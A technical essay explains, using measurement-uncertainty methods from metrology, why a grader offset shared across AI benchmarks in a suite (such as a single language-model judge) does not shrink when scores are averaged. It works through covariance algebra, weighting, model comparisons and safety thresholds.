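# Shared grader offsets in AI benchmark suites: why averaging scores does not shrink a common error

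## Graders as measuring instruments

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that testers give a model to measure an ability or a kind of bad behaviour. A benchmark suite combines several benchmarks, and its publisher usually reports one headline number per model, the suite average, which is the mean (sometimes weighted) of the model's benchmark scores. A grader turns each answer into a score. It may be a computer program, a pool of human annotators or a second language model, called a judge. When one grader marks several benchmarks in a suite, any tendency to mark too generously or too strictly affects all of their scores. The same problem occurs in metrology, the science of measurement, when one instrument with a slightly wrong zero takes every reading in a series.

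### From answers to a suite average

The Intelligence Index, a capability suite from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, depends a good deal on a single judge. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of the index is a weighted average of nine evaluations, and one language model, GPT-5.6 Luna at a medium reasoning setting, is the only judge for three of them.

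The simplest of the three is HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 hard academic questions. The judge compares the model's free-form answer with the reference answer and gives an item score of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The benchmark score is the share of questions answered correctly. AA-Omniscience has 3,000 factual questions. The judge sorts answers into correct, incorrect, partial and not attempted, and the index uses accuracy and one minus the hallucination rate. GDP.pdf has 100 tasks on long professional documents, with 1,275 criteria in total. The judge sees the task, the answer and one criterion at a time, but not the document, and an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion. Each model attempts each task five times, so the benchmark score is the share of 500 attempts that pass.

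The weights do the rest. These three evaluations carry 30% of the index. If the judge's leniency raised each of their scores by two points, the index would rise by 0.30 × 2 = 0.6 points, and nothing in the published number would reveal it. The full list of graders is more mixed:

| Evaluation | Weight | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 15% | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | GPT-5.6 Luna |
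| GDP.pdf | 5% | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Tests, plus a rubric with GPT-6 Luna as judge |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 15% | Panels of three judges from different developers |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 15% | Test suites |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Test suites |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 10% | Official grading server |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Programmatic checks |

Running code or an automatic checker settles 40% of the index, and the methodology names no judge for that portion. A program can be wrong too, but a faulty test normally affects only its own task. In AA-Briefcase, one judge sampled from a panel of three decides each check, and a given rubric check always goes to the same judge. The panel spreads the checks across three judges' biases, but it protects each individual verdict less than the word "panel" suggests.

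Grader sharing has increased, for good reason. Until August 2026, a different model graded each of Humanity's Last Exam (the parent of HLE-Diamond), AA-Omniscience and AA-LCR. Artificial Analysis (2026) then moved all three to GPT-5.6 Luna, which had shown strong agreement with human judgment in the firm's validation. Most models' index scores changed by less than a point, but another benchmark changed in the same release, so the shift does not isolate the effect of the new grader. The change may well have made each score more accurate. However, it also replaced three partly separate errors with a common one, and checking agreement on each benchmark separately does not account for this.

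Safety suites are built the same way. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes safety benchmarks as the most common way of dealing with AI risks and as an extension of computer science's older culture of standardised tests. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), a well-documented suite from Stanford, has five benchmarks. BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions on social bias, needs only exact match. Scores on the other four (SimpleSafetyTests, HarmBench, AnthropicRedTeam and XSTest) average the verdicts of two judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The suite score is the unweighted mean of the five benchmark scores.

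Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists five scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from release 1.16.0 of October 2025: 0.92, 1.00, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.96, an average of 0.97. Under the first release's grading scheme, the same pair of judges would produce four of those scores, and if both judges scored 0.02 too high, the average would rise by 0.016. HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* sets June 1, 2026 as the start of volunteer maintenance and rules out new evaluations on the leaderboards.

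The choice of safety judges is limited because they have to read harmful text without refusing. When Kaiyom and colleagues had several candidate judges grade one weak model's answers to HarmBench, GPT-4o returned a usable verdict every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in only 72.8% of cases. This constraint pushes separate benchmarks towards the same few judges, and publishers do not always name the ones they use. The Risk Index in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* averages six safety tests on a scale from 0 to 100, but the announcement describes only the tests and not their graders, so a reader cannot tell from it which errors the six have in common.

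Human graders can share an offset too. SimpleSafetyTests originally used hand labels for the answers of 15 models, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* reports that the benchmark's original evaluation used two human annotators alongside a GPT-4 judge. A larger pool of annotators averages away much of the difference between individuals, but not an error they have in common. Suppose one training session teaches all of them to apply the same guideline, under which a refusal followed by some general information counts as safe. They will then lean the same way on every benchmark where such answers occur, so the pool acts as a single instrument with respect to this error. The annotators will agree closely with one another, but their agreement will not be evidence against the lean.

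### Error, uncertainty and the bell curve

The vocabulary for such errors comes from *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a guide to measurement uncertainty from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), a body of international measurement and standards organisations. The guide distinguishes error from uncertainty. Error is the difference between a result and the value of the measurand, the quantity one set out to measure. Uncertainty is a figure for the spread of values that one could reasonably attribute to the measurand. Suppose careful experts would accept 700 of a model's 1,000 answers and a judge accepts 720. The error is +2 percentage points. Someone who has only the judge's 72% cannot know this error, but can still attach an uncertainty to the score, perhaps 1.5 points, from experience with similar judges. An uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation is called a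 standard uncertainty.

Random effects differ from one repetition to the next. A judge that samples its output may accept a borderline answer in one run and reject it in another, so three runs over the same answers might give 71.8, 72.3 and 71.9. Averaging more runs reduces how much this scatter affects the mean. Systematic effects persist through every repetition. If the grading prompt leads the judge to accept numbers without their units, all three scores will be too high. A tester who has measured such an effect can correct the score by the estimated amount, but the correction is itself uncertain.

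The variance of an error is its average squared distance from its mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. An error that is +2 or −2 points with equal chance has mean 0, variance 4 and standard deviation 2.

Covariance measures how much two errors vary together. It is the average product of their deviations from their means. If one judge grades two benchmarks and makes the same error on both, equally likely to be +2 or −2, the product is always 4, so the covariance is 4. If two unrelated judges with errors of that size each grade one benchmark, the product is +4 half the time and −4 half the time, so the covariance is 0.

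Correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, which puts it on a scale from −1 to 1. If each benchmark also has a further error of its own, again +2 or −2, the variance of each total error rises to 8 while the covariance under a common judge stays at 4, so the correlation is 4/8 = 0.5.

The Gaussian, or normal, distribution is a symmetrical bell curve completely determined by its mean and standard deviation. About 68% of values fall within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two. If a judge's errors are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 points, about one in twenty will exceed 4 points in either direction. The Gaussian is attractive largely because it simplifies the algebra. Sums of jointly Gaussian errors are also Gaussian, so means, variances and covariances are enough to describe an average of scores.

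### What re-running a judge can and cannot measure

JCGM recognises two ways to evaluate a standard uncertainty. A Type A evaluation is the statistical analysis of a series of observations. A Type B evaluation uses any other knowledge, such as earlier experience with the same kind of instrument.

Re-running a judge is the obvious Type A exercise. A tester passes the same 1,000 answers through the judge ten times, and the ten benchmark scores have a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The standard uncertainty of their mean, as far as run-to-run variation goes, is 0.4/√10, or about 0.13 points. That is a sound result about random effects and is silent on the judge's offset, for a reason that two lines of algebra make plain. Write the score from run r as

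y_r = t + c + e_r

where t is the true value, c the offset and e_r the scatter of that run. The mean of the runs is t + c + ē, with ē the mean scatter, and the distance of any run from that mean is e_r − ē. The offset has dropped out. A judge that returned identical verdicts every time would show no spread at all, and could still be five points too generous.

Knowledge of the shared offset c has to come from outside the runs. Suppose a tester concludes from published comparisons of similar judges with experts that the offset lies between −3 and +3 points, with every value in that range equally likely. The standard deviation of this uniform distribution is its half-width divided by √3, or about 1.7 points, and this is a Type B evaluation of the offset's standard uncertainty. JCGM treats a Type B figure like any other standard deviation when combining uncertainties. The ±3 range is only loosely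 supported, but leaving the offset out is much harder to defend, because it amounts to claiming that the offset's uncertainty is zero.

JCGM says that Type A and Type B do not always correspond to "random" and "systematic", and advises against the phrase "systematic uncertainty". For example, if experts re-grade 200 of the answers and the tester analyses the differences between their marks and the judge's, the result is a Type A evaluation of a systematic effect. Running the judge again would not measure that effect, because it compares the judge only with itself and not with a reference.

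### The additive model

For a suite of K benchmarks with a common grader, the model of the scores takes one line:

y_k = t_k + c + e_k, for k = 1, …, K

Here y_k is the published score on benchmark k and t_k is its true value. The shared offset c has the same size and sign on every benchmark. The independent error e_k, with standard uncertainty σ, includes everything specific to one benchmark, such as the scatter between runs. If the score is meant to apply beyond the benchmark's own questions, e_k also includes the sampling error from the choice of questions. With 1,000 questions and a success rate of 70%, the standard uncertainty from sampling is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points.

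For a given grader, c is a single number that stays the same across benchmarks. Its standard uncertainty σ_c reflects the tester's incomplete knowledge of that number. The distribution for c has mean zero once the tester has made every correction that the evidence supports.

The covariance between two scores' errors is the mean of (c + e_j)(c + e_k), which multiplies out to c² + c·e_j + c·e_k + e_j·e_k. The last three terms average to zero because c, e_j and e_k are independent with mean zero, leaving σ_c². Each score's error has variance σ_c² + σ², so the correlation between any two is σ_c²/(σ_c² + σ²). With the figures above, 1.7 points for the offset and 1.4 for the independent error, the correlation is about 0.6. Averaging over benchmarks shrinks the contribution of the e_k but leaves c unchanged. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) lists unjustified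 omission of such dependencies among the faults that can lead to wrong decisions when someone checks a result against a specification.

The model assumes that the grader's error shifts every benchmark's score by its full amount. A benchmark's loading is how strongly its score responds to that error, and a pure offset has a loading of 1 everywhere. Under real scoring rules, loadings differ. If a judge wrongly rejects 1% of what it should pass, an AI model that deserves 50% on HLE-Diamond loses half a point. A GDP.pdf task has about 13 criteria on average, and an answer must meet all of them. If the same judge's mistakes are independent, a flawless answer to such a task fails with probability 1 − 0.99¹³, or about 12%, so an AI model that deserves 50% loses about six points. The loading is therefore about twelve times as large on GDP.pdf as on HLE-Diamond. Benchmarks graded by a program have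 a loading of 0.

The remaining term, t_k, is the true value. It is clear for an arithmetic problem, where an answer is either right or wrong, but whether an answer is harmful or well argued depends on a reference that is itself a human judgement. JCGM's example of a steel bar about one metre long shows how detailed the definition of such a value must be. The bar's length can be stated to the nearest millimetre without mentioning temperature, but to state it to the nearest micrometre, the temperature has to be part of the definition of what is being measured. Similarly, "the share of harmless answers" is an adequate definition if ten points either way do not matter. At a precision of one point, the definition has to name the reference procedure: which experts, under which guideline, with what rule for settling disagreements. The true value is then the score this procedure would give to the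 same answers, averaged over many repetitions, and c is the grader's offset from it. Two expert panels with different guidelines define two measurands, so a grader can have an offset of zero against one and three points against the other. If the chosen experts are themselves lenient by some other standard, their leniency is part of t_k, and comparing the grader with those experts will not reveal it.

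## Why averaging does not shrink a common offset

A judge that adds three points to every benchmark score in a suite also adds three points to the suite average, however many benchmarks there are. In practice the tester doesn't know the exact offset, only its standard uncertainty, and needs to work out how that affects the uncertainty of the average. D'Agostini (1995), in *Probability and Measurement Uncertainty in Physics*, works through this problem for a laboratory instrument whose zero is uncertain. The same solution applies to graders with little change beyond the names of the quantities.

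### From one score to a covariance matrix

Take a single benchmark first, with score y = t + c + e. The tester has no strong prior view of the true value t, believes that the offset c is Gaussian around zero with standard uncertainty σ_c, and treats the independent error e as Gaussian with standard uncertainty σ. If someone revealed c, the tester would subtract it, and the remaining belief about t would be a bell curve centred on y − c with standard deviation σ. Nobody reveals it, so the tester averages these curves over all the values c might have, weighting each value by its probability. The result is again a bell curve. Its centre is y and its variance is

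σ² + σ_c²

Suppose σ is 2 points and σ_c is 3 points. The variance of a single score is then 4 + 9 = 13, and its standard uncertainty is √13, or 3.61 points. For a single score, the offset acts like one more source of noise.

The difference appears with a second benchmark, where averaging over c gives the two true values a joint distribution with covariance σ_c², as derived earlier for the additive model. The covariance here is 9, so the correlation is 9/13, or 0.69. If the first score is 3.6 points too high, the best guess is that the second is about 2.5 points too high.

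For K benchmarks, D'Agostini avoids long integrals by treating the offset as one more measured quantity, with a best estimate of 0 and a variance of σ_c². This gives K + 1 inputs, namely the K independent errors and c. None of them is correlated with any other, so their covariance matrix V_X has the variances σ², …, σ², σ_c² on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. A second matrix, M, records how strongly each score responds to each input. Row k has a 1 in the column for e_k, a 1 in the column for c, and zeros elsewhere. The standard rule for carrying variances through a linear relation then gives the covariance matrix of the scores:

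V_Y = M V_X Mᵀ

The entry for scores j and k adds up the variances of the inputs that both scores contain. A score shares both of its inputs with itself, so the diagonal entries are σ² + σ_c². Two different scores share only c, so every other entry is σ_c². For three benchmarks and the figures above, the matrix is:

| | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 1 | 13 | 9 | 9 |
| Score 2 | 9 | 13 | 9 |
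| Score 3 | 9 | 9 | 13 |

JCGM recommends the same method for any common influence, such as a thermometer that supplies the temperature correction for two different measurements. Making the influence a separate input to the calculation leaves the remaining inputs independent.

### The variance of the average

The variance of an average of K scores is the sum of all the entries in their covariance matrix, divided by K². There are K diagonal entries of σ² + σ_c² and K(K − 1) other entries of σ_c². They add up to Kσ² + K²σ_c², so

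Var(average) = σ²/K + σ_c²

Only the independent part of the variance is divided by K, the number of benchmarks. With ten benchmarks, the variance of the average is 4/10 + 9 = 9.4, so its standard uncertainty is 3.07 points. With a hundred benchmarks, the standard uncertainty is still 3.01 points.

There are two easy ways to get this wrong. A tester may leave the offset out altogether, perhaps because the only uncertainty to hand comes from re-running the judge and resampling the questions. Ten benchmarks then appear to give an uncertainty of 2/√10, or 0.63 points. A more careful tester may include the offset in each score's uncertainty, getting 3.61 points, but then combine the ten scores as if their errors were independent. That gives 3.61/√10, or 1.14 points. Both mistakes get worse as the suite grows:

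| Benchmarks | Correct uncertainty | Offset left out | Covariances left out | Equivalent number of benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.61 | 2.00 | 3.61 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.21 | 1.15 | 2.08 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 3.07 | 0.63 | 1.14 | 1.38 |
| 30 | 3.02 | 0.37 | 0.66 | 1.42 |
| 100 | 3.01 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 1.44 |

The last column answers a practical question: how many benchmarks with entirely separate errors, each with the same total uncertainty of 3.61 points, would give an average this precise? The equivalent number is the variance of one score divided by the variance of the average:

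K_eq = (σ² + σ_c²) / (σ²/K + σ_c²) = K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between two scores' errors. Ten benchmarks with a common judge are worth 1.4 independent ones. As K grows, the equivalent number approaches 1/ρ, here 1.44, so no suite of this kind can ever be worth two. This concerns precision only. Ten benchmarks still cover ten different abilities, and a publisher may want them for that reason.

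A smaller offset adds less uncertainty, but it still becomes the larger source of error in a big enough suite. If σ_c were half a point, the average of ten benchmarks would have an uncertainty of 0.81 points, not far above the 0.63 expected without a common offset. The offset's variance exceeds that of the averaged independent errors once K exceeds (σ/σ_c)², which is 16 benchmarks in this case.

Carobbi and Pennecchi (2015), in *Bayesian Analysis of Repeated Measurements Affected by a Systematic Error*, start from the same matrix and drop the assumption that the tester knows σ. They estimate it from the scatter s of n readings of one quantity, and the variance of the result becomes

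(n − 1)/(n − 3) × s²/n + u_e²

where u_e is their symbol for the standard uncertainty of the common error. For ten readings with s = 2 and u_e = 3, the standard uncertainty is 3.08. Having to estimate σ therefore costs about 0.02 points on top of the 3.07, which is negligible beside the offset.

The same structure appears in data from language-model judges. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer the 80 two-turn questions of MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark scored from 1 to 10, and then had all five grade all the answers. They split the variance of a benchmark score into parts for the questions, the randomness of the answers, the judge and a residual. The judge's part depends only on the number of judges, so adding more questions or more answers per question does not change it.

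With one judge and one answer per question, the judge accounted for more than 94% of the variance for every model Zhu and colleagues tested. For Llama 3.3 70B, it accounted for 0.503 of 0.531. Even an unlimited supply of similar questions would have reduced the standard deviation of that model's score only from 0.73 to 0.71. Zhu and colleagues average over questions within one benchmark, not over benchmarks, but the algebra is the same wherever one judge's offset enters every term. They also show that the decomposition needs only finite variances. The Gaussian assumption becomes important when converting 3.07 points into a 95% interval.

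Particle physicists often quote an average's statistical and systematic uncertainties separately. Erler (2015) explains in *On the combination procedure of correlated errors* that statistical errors scale differently with sample size from most systematic ones, and often shrink faster as the sample grows. Reported this way, a suite average of 70 would be written as 70 ± 0.6 (independent) ± 3.0 (grader), and readers could see that adding benchmarks would reduce only the 0.6.

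D'Agostini gives a matching shortcut, which is to average the results using their individual uncertainties and then add the common uncertainty in quadrature. In a worked example, two results have individual uncertainties of 0.10 and 0.11 and a common uncertainty of 0.10, so their total uncertainties are 0.14 and 0.15. Their average has an uncertainty of 0.12, only slightly less than the 0.14 of the first result alone.

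### Why better weights do not help

A tester might hope that cleverer weights would do what a plain average cannot. D'Agostini takes two measurements of the same quantity, x₁ and x₂, with individual uncertainties σ₁ and σ₂ and a common offset uncertainty σ_c, and finds the value that fits both best given their full covariance matrix. The best estimate is

(x₁σ₂² + x₂σ₁²) / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

and its variance is

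σ₁²σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²) + σ_c²

The best weights do not depend on σ_c, so they are the same as they would be without the offset. The full σ_c² stays in the variance. With σ₁ = 1, σ₂ = 3 and σ_c = 3, the best weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Compared with equal weights, they reduce the independent part of the uncertainty from 1.58 points to 0.95, but the total only falls from 3.39 to 3.15.

The weights of an average add up to 1, so an offset c shared by all K scores adds c × (w₁ + … + w_K) = c to the average, whatever the individual weights are. Weights that add up to zero would remove the offset, but the result would be a difference between scores, not an average.

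Changing the weights in a benchmark suite to gain precision also changes what the average measures. D'Agostini's two measurements are of the same quantity, so any weighted average of them estimates that quantity. The benchmarks in a suite have different true values, so the true value of their average depends on the weights.

### Why agreement between benchmarks does not reveal the offset

The difference between two scores from the same judge is

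y_j − y_k = (t_j − t_k) + (e_j − e_k)

and c has dropped out. Suppose a model deserves 60, 64 and 70 on three benchmarks. A judge three points too lenient gives it 63, 67 and 73, and a judge three points too strict gives it 57, 61 and 67. The order, the gaps and the standard deviation are the same in both cases. Any check that uses only the relations between these scores will give the same result for both judges. (The same cancellation is good news for anyone comparing two models under a common judge, so long as the offset is the same for both.)

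Re-running the judge does not reveal the offset either, as the earlier algebra showed. Carobbi and Pennecchi show this exactly for repeated readings of one quantity. The probability of the data splits into one factor containing the scatter of the readings and σ, and another containing their mean and the common uncertainty u_e. The practical consequence, according to JCGM, is that laboratories checking an instrument by comparing its observed and predicted variability should include in the prediction only components that could show up in the observations.

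The offset also won't appear as a correlation on a leaderboard. A tester might look for the 0.69 derived above by correlating fifty models' scores on two benchmarks. But if the judge adds the same three points to every model's score on both benchmarks, all the scores shift equally and the correlation doesn't change. The tester mostly sees the correlation between the models' abilities. D'Agostini makes a related remark that estimating the covariance from detector data in the ordinary way would require a sample of detectors, each of which measured all the quantities. For a benchmark suite, that means a sample of judges, each of which grades the whole suite.

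Comparing benchmarks with different graders does not identify the offset on its own either. If a judge grades benchmark j and a program grades benchmark k, the difference between their scores includes both c and the difference in true scores, t_j − t_k. A model may score five points higher on j because the judge is lenient or because j is easier. Separating the two effects requires outside knowledge of a true score, such as expert grades for some of the answers.

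### Resistors and thermometers

JCGM gives an example from metrology in which a laboratory builds a 10 kΩ reference resistance from ten 1,000 Ω resistors in series. The laboratory has calibrated all ten against the same standard resistor, which has a standard uncertainty of 100 mΩ, and the comparisons add negligible uncertainty. If the standard is off by 100 mΩ, all ten resistors are off by the same amount in the same direction, so the errors add. The uncertainty of the total is 10 × 100 mΩ = 1 Ω. The formula for independent errors gives √10 × 100 mΩ, or 0.32 Ω, which JCGM calls incorrect because it ignores the correlation between the calibrated values.

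Dividing this result by ten gives the uncertainty of the mean resistance, 100 mΩ, which is the same as for a single resistor. This is the σ = 0 case of the formula for the suite average.

*Good practice in evaluating measurement uncertainty* (van der Veen, Cox and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that is closer to a benchmark suite, because the measurements have both shared and separate errors. A laboratory calibrates a liquid-in-glass thermometer by comparing it with the average of two platinum resistance thermometers. Both platinum thermometers were calibrated against the same reference thermometer, which contributes 0.00250 K to the uncertainty of each, and both sit in the same bath, whose uneven temperature contributes 0.00098 K. The other contributions, mainly from each thermometer's stability over time, are separate. In total, the two thermometers have standard uncertainties of 0.00316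 K and 0.00319 K.

The covariance is the sum of the squares of the two common contributions, and the correlation is about 0.72, close to the 0.69 of the judge example. With the covariance included, the average has an uncertainty of 0.00294 K. This correct value is 30% greater than the 0.00225 K obtained without it. A second thermometer reduces the uncertainty by only about 7%, and adding more thermometers with the same reference and the same bath could not bring it below 0.0027 K.

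Van der Veen and colleagues point out that failing to evaluate a covariance is equivalent to setting it to zero, a choice that needs justification like any other. Chemists often find the pH of a solution by interpolating between certified values for standard solutions. If they treat the errors of those values as independent, they calculate a smaller uncertainty for the interpolated pH than the certified values have. They could then use the interpolated values as new standards, interpolate again and reduce the calculated uncertainty further without making another measurement. Similarly, if a benchmark's publisher split it into subsets and averaged the subset scores while ignoring their covariance, the calculated uncertainty from the judge's offset would shrink.

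Whether an error is common can depend on how the work was organised. When a laboratory calibrates two weights, the correction for air buoyancy is best treated as common if both calibrations took place on the same day, and as independent if the weather changed in between. Similarly, two benchmarks graded by the same version of a hosted judge share that version's offset. If the provider updated the model between the two runs, part of the offset may differ even though the judge's name is the same.

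Readers of a leaderboard seldom know enough to work out a covariance. Van der Veen and colleagues suggest that the customer of a calibration laboratory can guess the correlation coefficient instead, since it must lie between −1 and 1 and its sign is often obvious. If ten scores each have an uncertainty of 3.61 points, guessing a correlation of 0.5 gives an uncertainty of 2.67 points for their average. This rough figure is much closer to the correct 3.07 than the 1.14 obtained by implicitly assuming zero correlation.

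### When only some benchmarks share a judge

Most suites use more than one kind of grader. Suppose that one judge grades 4 of the 10 benchmarks, and that programs with no offset grade the other 6. The offset enters the average with a weight of 4/10, so the variance is

σ²/10 + (4/10)² σ_c² = 0.4 + 1.44 = 1.84

and the uncertainty is 1.36 points. The offset's contribution grows in proportion to the judge's share of the suite while the independent part stays at 0.63 points. With these figures, the offset becomes the larger part as soon as the judge grades three benchmarks.

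Here, unlike with a fully shared judge, the choice of weights affects the offset. Dropping the four judge-graded benchmarks would reduce the uncertainty to 2/√6, or 0.82 points, but the average would then describe only abilities that a program can check.

Suppose that two judges grade five benchmarks each and that their offsets are independent, each with a standard uncertainty of 3 points. Each offset has a weight of one half, so the variance is 0.4 + (0.25 + 0.25) × 9 = 4.9 and the uncertainty is 2.21 points. An uneven split reduces the uncertainty less. If one judge grades nine benchmarks and the other grades one, it is 2.79 points. With ten independent judges, one for each benchmark, the uncertainty falls to 1.14 points, the same value that the careless calculation gave for a single judge.

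These gains assume that the two judges' offsets are independent. If the offsets have a correlation r, the variance with an even split is 0.4 + 4.5 × (1 + r). At r = 0.5 the uncertainty is 2.67 points, and at r = 1 it is back to 3.07. There is good reason to expect some correlation. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) notes that the usual defences, such as combining several judges and reporting how well they agree, do not address biases the judges share. In its example, language-model judges' ratings of verbosity had a correlation of 0.87 with the answer's raw length, compared with 0.44 for human raters. Two judges from different companies could easily make the same mistake on a benchmark that depends on such ratings.

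The general formula covers all these cases. Let w_k be the weight of benchmark k, σ_k its independent uncertainty, σ_g the standard uncertainty of grader g's offset, and λ_kg the loading of benchmark k on that offset, which is 0 if the grader has no part in it. For graders with independent offsets,

Var(average) = Σ_k w_k² σ_k² + Σ_g L_g² σ_g², with L_g = Σ_k w_k λ_kg

L_g, the suite's overall loading on grader g, is the sum of the weighted loadings. Because the error is common, the tester adds the loadings before squaring, whereas separate errors would be squared before adding. If the offsets of graders g and h have correlation r, the pair adds a further 2r L_g L_h σ_g σ_h to the variance.

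Several common errors can affect a benchmark at once. D'Agostini considers three quantities and three calibration constants, one affecting the first two quantities, another the last two, and another all three. The constants are scale factors, which multiply a reading instead of adding to it, but offsets can be shared in the same way. The covariance of any two quantities has a term for each constant that affects both. In AI evaluation, the shared sources of error might be a judge, a template for grading prompts and a guideline on what counts as a refusal.

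A publisher cannot determine a judge's influence from the weights alone, because loadings can matter more. If the three evaluations in the Intelligence Index that GPT-5.6 Luna alone judges all had a loading of 1, the overall loading would be 0.30. But in the earlier example of a judge that wrongly rejects 1% of what it should pass, GDP.pdf (weight 5%) had a loading about twelve times that of HLE-Diamond (10%). If HLE-Diamond and AA-Omniscience (15%) both have a loading of 1, the overall loading is 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05 × 12 = 0.85. An uncertainty of half a point on HLE-Diamond then contributes 0.43 points to the index instead of 0.15, and about 70% of that comes through GDP.pdf. These figures are only illustrative, because the factor of twelve holds for one kind of mistake and for a model whose correct score is 50%.

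A loading can even be negative. Zhu and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient of their five judges on MT-Bench but one of the harshest on MindEval, a benchmark of mental-health conversations. Some of the judge's error would cancel in a suite that combined the two, but a tester could count on this only after measuring the judge on both benchmarks.

### A fixed judge has only one offset

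A sceptic may object that this analysis treats a constant as random. The suite uses one judge, whose offset on this suite is a single number, perhaps +2.3 points, and a constant has no variance. On this view, σ_c and the covariances are zero, so the average of ten benchmarks has an uncertainty of 0.63 points.

The premise can be literally true. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that earlier work found no variation between runs of open-weight judges on local machines at temperature zero, the setting that removes deliberate randomness from a model's output. GPT-4o was not fully consistent even at that setting. When a judge's scores do not vary between runs, the covariance between two of them over repeated runs is zero.

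But σ_c describes the tester's incomplete knowledge of the offset, not its variation from run to run. D'Agostini bases the whole derivation on probability as a degree of belief, so a fixed number can have a probability distribution as long as nobody knows its value. A voltmeter's zero error is as constant as a judge's offset, and the voltmeter's maker still has to state how large that error might be.

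A known offset should be subtracted, as the objection implies. If the best estimate of the offset is z₀, D'Agostini's result becomes a Gaussian centred on y − z₀, and σ_c is the uncertainty that remains after the subtraction. Suppose a comparison with experts suggests that the judge is 2 points too lenient, with a standard uncertainty of 1 point. The tester subtracts 2 points from the average of ten benchmarks, and the corrected average has an uncertainty of √(0.4 + 1), or 1.18 points. If the comparison were perfect, σ_c would be zero and the sceptic's 0.63 would be correct. JCGM advises against leaving a known offset in the result and widening the uncertainty to cover it, except in very special circumstances. A sceptic who does not know the offset must include σ_c in the uncertainty.

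Measurements of real judges support the earlier point that a consistent judge can still be biased. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judges using about 541,000 judgements. Two judges in production use had test–retest reliability above 0.95 but also a severe position bias, a tendency to favour an answer based on its place in the prompt. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judges grade 2,377 student essays at least three times each. One or two gradings were enough to produce scores that the same judge would reproduce. Yet the judges were less accurate than a second trained human on the Portuguese essays and on three of the four sets of English ones, which Sunkavalli sums up as "replication sharpens a biased number". *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) concludes that answering questions about the judge itself requires correct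 labels or varied wordings of its instructions.

Readers who are uneasy with degrees of belief, as D'Agostini acknowledges many physicists are, can instead read σ_c as the spread of offsets over a population of judges from which the publisher picked one. Zhu and colleagues model it this way, treating each judge's offset as a fixed constant, so that the variance comes entirely from which judge is drawn. Sunkavalli's 12 judges give an idea of such a spread, since the harshest and the most lenient differed by 219 points on a scale of 1,000 when they graded the same Portuguese essays. The population reading fits when the publisher could as easily have chosen another judge, but it fits less well when the publisher chose this one because it agreed with human graders, since that evidence should make σ_c smaller than the spread over all candidates.

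A reader who does not want to assign a probability to c can still bound it. The average has an error of c + ē, where ē is the mean of the independent errors. If the judge's offset c is certainly no larger than 5 points, that bound stays at 5 points for every K. The dispute over what probability means affects how to combine c and ē, but either way only ē shrinks as K grows.

The population reading also misses any bias that all the judges share. Zhu and colleagues measure each judge's offset from the mean of their five-judge panel, so a bias common to all five becomes part of the value they treat as true. If every candidate judge accepts the same kind of plausible but wrong proof, all the scores will be too high, but the spread between judges, and the σ_c that a tester derives from it, will be small. The belief reading misses the bias too if the tester has never thought of it. JCGM notes that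 an unrecognised effect contributes to the error of a result but cannot be part of its stated uncertainty.

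## Comparing models and testing against a threshold

Averaging does not shrink a judge's offset, but subtracting one model's score from another's removes it, provided that the same judge graded both models and erred by the same amount on both. The offset may therefore matter little to someone who only wants to know which of two models is better. It does not cancel when a safety team tests whether a model has reached a fixed score.

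### Sums and differences

For two readings with individual uncertainties σ₁ and σ₂ and a common offset, D'Agostini finds

Var(sum) = σ₁² + σ₂² + (2σ_c)²

Var(difference) = σ₁² + σ₂²

The shared offset doubles when two benchmark scores are added and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. If each score has an independent error of σ = 2 points and the offset has an uncertainty of σ_c = 3 points, the uncertainty is √(4 + 4 + 36), or 6.63 points, for the sum and √8, or 2.83 points, for the difference. A tester who treated the two scores' total errors as independent would get √26, or 5.10 points, in both cases, which is too small for the sum and too large for the difference.

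The same formula applies to the suite averages of two models, A and B. With ten benchmarks, the difference between the averages has an uncertainty of √(0.4 + 0.4), or 0.89 points, compared with 3.07 for each average on its own. If A leads by two points, the chance that B is really the better model is only about 1%. Adding benchmarks is also worthwhile again, because only independent errors remain: with forty, the uncertainty falls to 0.45 points. (If both models answer the same questions, some of the error from the choice of questions cancels too, and these figures are slightly too high.)

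The grader offset cancels only if the same judge scored both models. With different judges, two independent offsets of 3 points each would give the difference an uncertainty of √(0.8 + 18), or 4.34 points, which is larger than the uncertainty of either score alone. This problem arises when a developer compares its own model's score with one that a rival obtained from another judge.

### A fixed threshold

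Suppose a safety policy requires a suite average of at least 90 and a model scores 92. No judge produced the 90, so it contains no offset to cancel the one in the model's score.

The simplest way to estimate the chance that the model's true average is below 90 is to use a flat prior, which treats all true values as equally plausible before the grading. The tester's belief about the true average is then a bell curve centred on the score of 92. If the tester ignores the offset, the curve has a standard deviation of 0.63 points, so the threshold is 3.2 standard deviations below the score and the chance of a wrong pass is about 0.1%. Including the offset raises the standard deviation to 3.07 points, so the threshold is only 0.65 standard deviations below the score and the chance is about 26%.

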